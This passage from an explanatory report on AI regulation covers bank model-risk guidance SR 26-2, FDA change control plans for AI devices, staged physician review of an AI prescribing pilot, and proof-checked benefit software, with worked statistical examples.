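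The guidance excludes generative AI (including language models) and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. So it covers a trained credit model but not a language model that ranks applicants, and it may not cover a points table that a loan officer wrote by hand. According to a footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a vendor's commentary, banks should use their own governance to decide on controls for whatever the guidance doesn't cover.

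Bankers welcomed the change. The head of the American Bankers Association said in the ABA Banking Journal (2026) that the old guidance had created uncertainty about AI and made it harder for banks to innovate. But American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that banks now have to work out the risks of AI, especially agentic AI, by themselves. The agencies said they would ask for public comments on AI, but they were still only planning to when CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) appeared in July.

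Voluntary guidance can help a careful bank organize how it oversees its own models. It is much less useful to an outside supervisor, because a bank that ignores it may lack the records an examiner would want. It does nothing for credit applicants, though Regulation B still entitles them to reasons for an adverse decision, even when the lender uses a language model that the guidance doesn't cover.

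### Testing a device and planning its changes

Medical regulators have long relied on tests more than on explanations. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges an AI device mainly by evidence that it is safe and effective for a stated use, and doesn't generally require the developer to explain each output. Many devices qualify because they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, so the FDA can permit a device that no one has tested in a randomized trial.

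Updates are a problem for this approach because a test of last year's model is weak evidence of how a retrained one will perform. Since a 2022 change in the law, a developer can ask the FDA to authorize a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The developer can then make those changes without a new application. The EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale.

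Suppose a program flags strokes on brain scans, and its plan lets the developer retrain it every year on scans from new machines. Each new version must find at least 92% of the strokes in a test set with 400 stroke cases. With that many cases, a measured rate of 92% has a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points either way, so the plan should specify whether the measured rate or the lower end of its margin must reach 92%. It should also require new test scans each year, so that the developer can't pass by luck after trying many versions on the same cases.

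A plan like this gives a regulator strong evidence about average performance and a record of which version was in use when an accident happened. Hospitals can rely on this information when they choose a system. A doctor can't use it to determine whether the program is right about a particular patient, and it doesn't provide reasons the patient could dispute. The plan can reveal unequal performance only if it requires separate results for groups such as women and older patients.

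### Reviewing fewer decisions as evidence builds up

A regulator can also require people to review an AI system's decisions and relax that requirement in stages. Suppose a state runs a pilot in which an AI system issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm one mistake can do.

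If the physician finds no serious error among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, with 95% confidence. After 500 patients without a serious error, that limit falls to about 0.6%. The weekly sample is better at catching sudden failures than rare ones. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong and the physician checked 20 a week, she would have an 18% chance of finding an error in any given week and an 87% chance over ten weeks. The count should restart with each new version of the model, since the first 500 patients are evidence about the old one.

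These figures assume that the physician recognizes every mistake. In the experiment with biased pneumonia predictions, hospital clinicians often followed bad advice, even when a heat map showed a clue to the bias. To test the physician as well as the system, the state could have her choose a treatment for some patients before she sees the AI's choice, and occasionally give her a case with a planted error.

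Staged review prevents harm while a system is new, and produces the evidence a supervisor needs to loosen the rules or stop the pilot. It also gives patients a person to ask, at least in the early stages. But a physician who only approved a prescription may not know what the AI relied on, and so may be unable to tell a patient why she got one cream and not another. Review also gets expensive when a firm makes millions of decisions, so it would soon cover only a sample of them.

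### Outputs that carry their own proof

For some tasks, nobody needs to know how an AI system found its answer, because a simple program can check the answer. Suppose a housing benefit covers 60% of the rent above 30% of a household's income, up to €400 a month. A language model writes software to calculate the benefit, along with a formal proof that the software gives the amount in this rule for every possible rent and income. A proof checker, a small program that accepts only valid logical steps, then checks each line of the proof. If it accepts the proof, the software follows the rule, regardless of how the model produced the software.

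A proof that the software applies the rule is stronger than a test on 10,000 households, because it also covers the households that nobody tested. It is also stronger than an explanation from the model, which might describe the code incorrectly. The rule itself justifies each result, and a family can check its own result by hand. For a family with €1,000 in rent and €2,000 in income, 30% of income is €600, the rent exceeds that by €400, and 60% of €400 is €240.

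The proof can't show that the rule in the software matches the law. If a programmer wrote "income" where the statute says "income after tax", the checker would accept a proof of the wrong formula. So a lawyer has to compare the formal rule with the statute, which takes far less time than reading all the code. The proof also can't detect an incorrect income in the family's file, so the family still needs to see its data.

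Lending and hiring have no such rule to check against, because no formula defines who will repay or who will do a job well. A lender can sometimes prove a narrower property, for example that its model never raises an applicant's risk when her debt falls and nothing else changes. This would rule out some absurd reasons in refusal notices and help a supervisor. An applicant would still need the lender's reason for refusing her, because a model can have this property and still refuse her because of someone else's debt.
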